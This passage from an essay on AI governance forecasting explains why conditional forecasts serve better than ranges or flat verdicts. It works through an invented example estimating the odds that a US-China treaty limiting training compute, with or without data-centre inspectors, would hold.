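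Analysts can try not to discourage people without saying anything false. They can say which actions would raise the chance of governing AI successfully, or give officials a preliminary estimate before publishing it. If either of two forecasts would come true if people believed it, analysts can publish both and explain what determines the outcome. Withholding a verdict altogether is harder to justify, because it leaves the public debate to people with less evidence or fewer scruples. Shading a verdict might be defensible in an extreme case, but an analyst would have to be sure how people would react, and there is little evidence on that.

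### Conditional forecasts, ranges and feasibility

A conditional forecast gives the chance of success if governments take a particular action. This removes much of the temptation to skew the estimate. In the effort example, "60 percent with full effort and zero with none" is true whatever anyone publishes, because it doesn't predict how hard people will try. Discouraged and complacent readers can also both see from it that success depends on their effort.

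A range such as "between 0 and 60 percent" contains the same two numbers but leaves out what moves the outcome from one to the other. Readers can take the low end as a reason to give up or the high end as a reason to relax. Ranges work better for uncertainty about facts, such as how often inspectors would find a hidden data centre.

Separating feasibility from likelihood also helps when a verdict is stated in words. Someone who says that a pause in AI development "isn't feasible" may mean that nobody could detect cheating, or that governments will not agree to pause. Engineers can investigate whether cheating is detectable, but whether governments will agree depends partly on officials who may be reading the verdict. Those officials should not mistake a forecast of their own reluctance for a technical obstacle.

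Take the flat verdict "No treaty limiting frontier AI will hold." With invented numbers, an analyst could rewrite it like this:

> Suppose the United States and China agree by the end of 2027 to limit the computing power used to train any one model. If they let inspectors into their largest data centres, the chance that both keep to the limit for two years is about 50 percent. Without inspectors, it is about 10 percent. At present, the chance of an agreement with inspectors is about 15 percent, and the chance of one without them is about 25 percent. The 50 percent estimate should fall if trials show that a country could hide a large training run.

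The overall chance of a treaty that holds is 0.15 × 50 percent plus 0.25 × 10 percent, or 10 percent. The flat verdict was a fair summary of a poor outlook, though too certain. But the longer version shows that most of that chance depends on agreement on inspectors. If diplomats raised the chance of an inspected treaty from 15 to 40 percent and nothing else changed, the overall chance would rise to 22.5 percent.

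Conditional forecasts have their own weaknesses. If the two countries never admit inspectors, nobody will find out whether 50 percent was right. Smaller forecasts, such as how many hidden training runs inspectors will find in a trial, can help. The gap between 50 and 10 percent may also exaggerate what inspectors achieve, because governments willing to admit them are probably more willing to keep the limit anyway. An analyst advising diplomats should therefore add a separate estimate for a country that accepts inspectors only under pressure.
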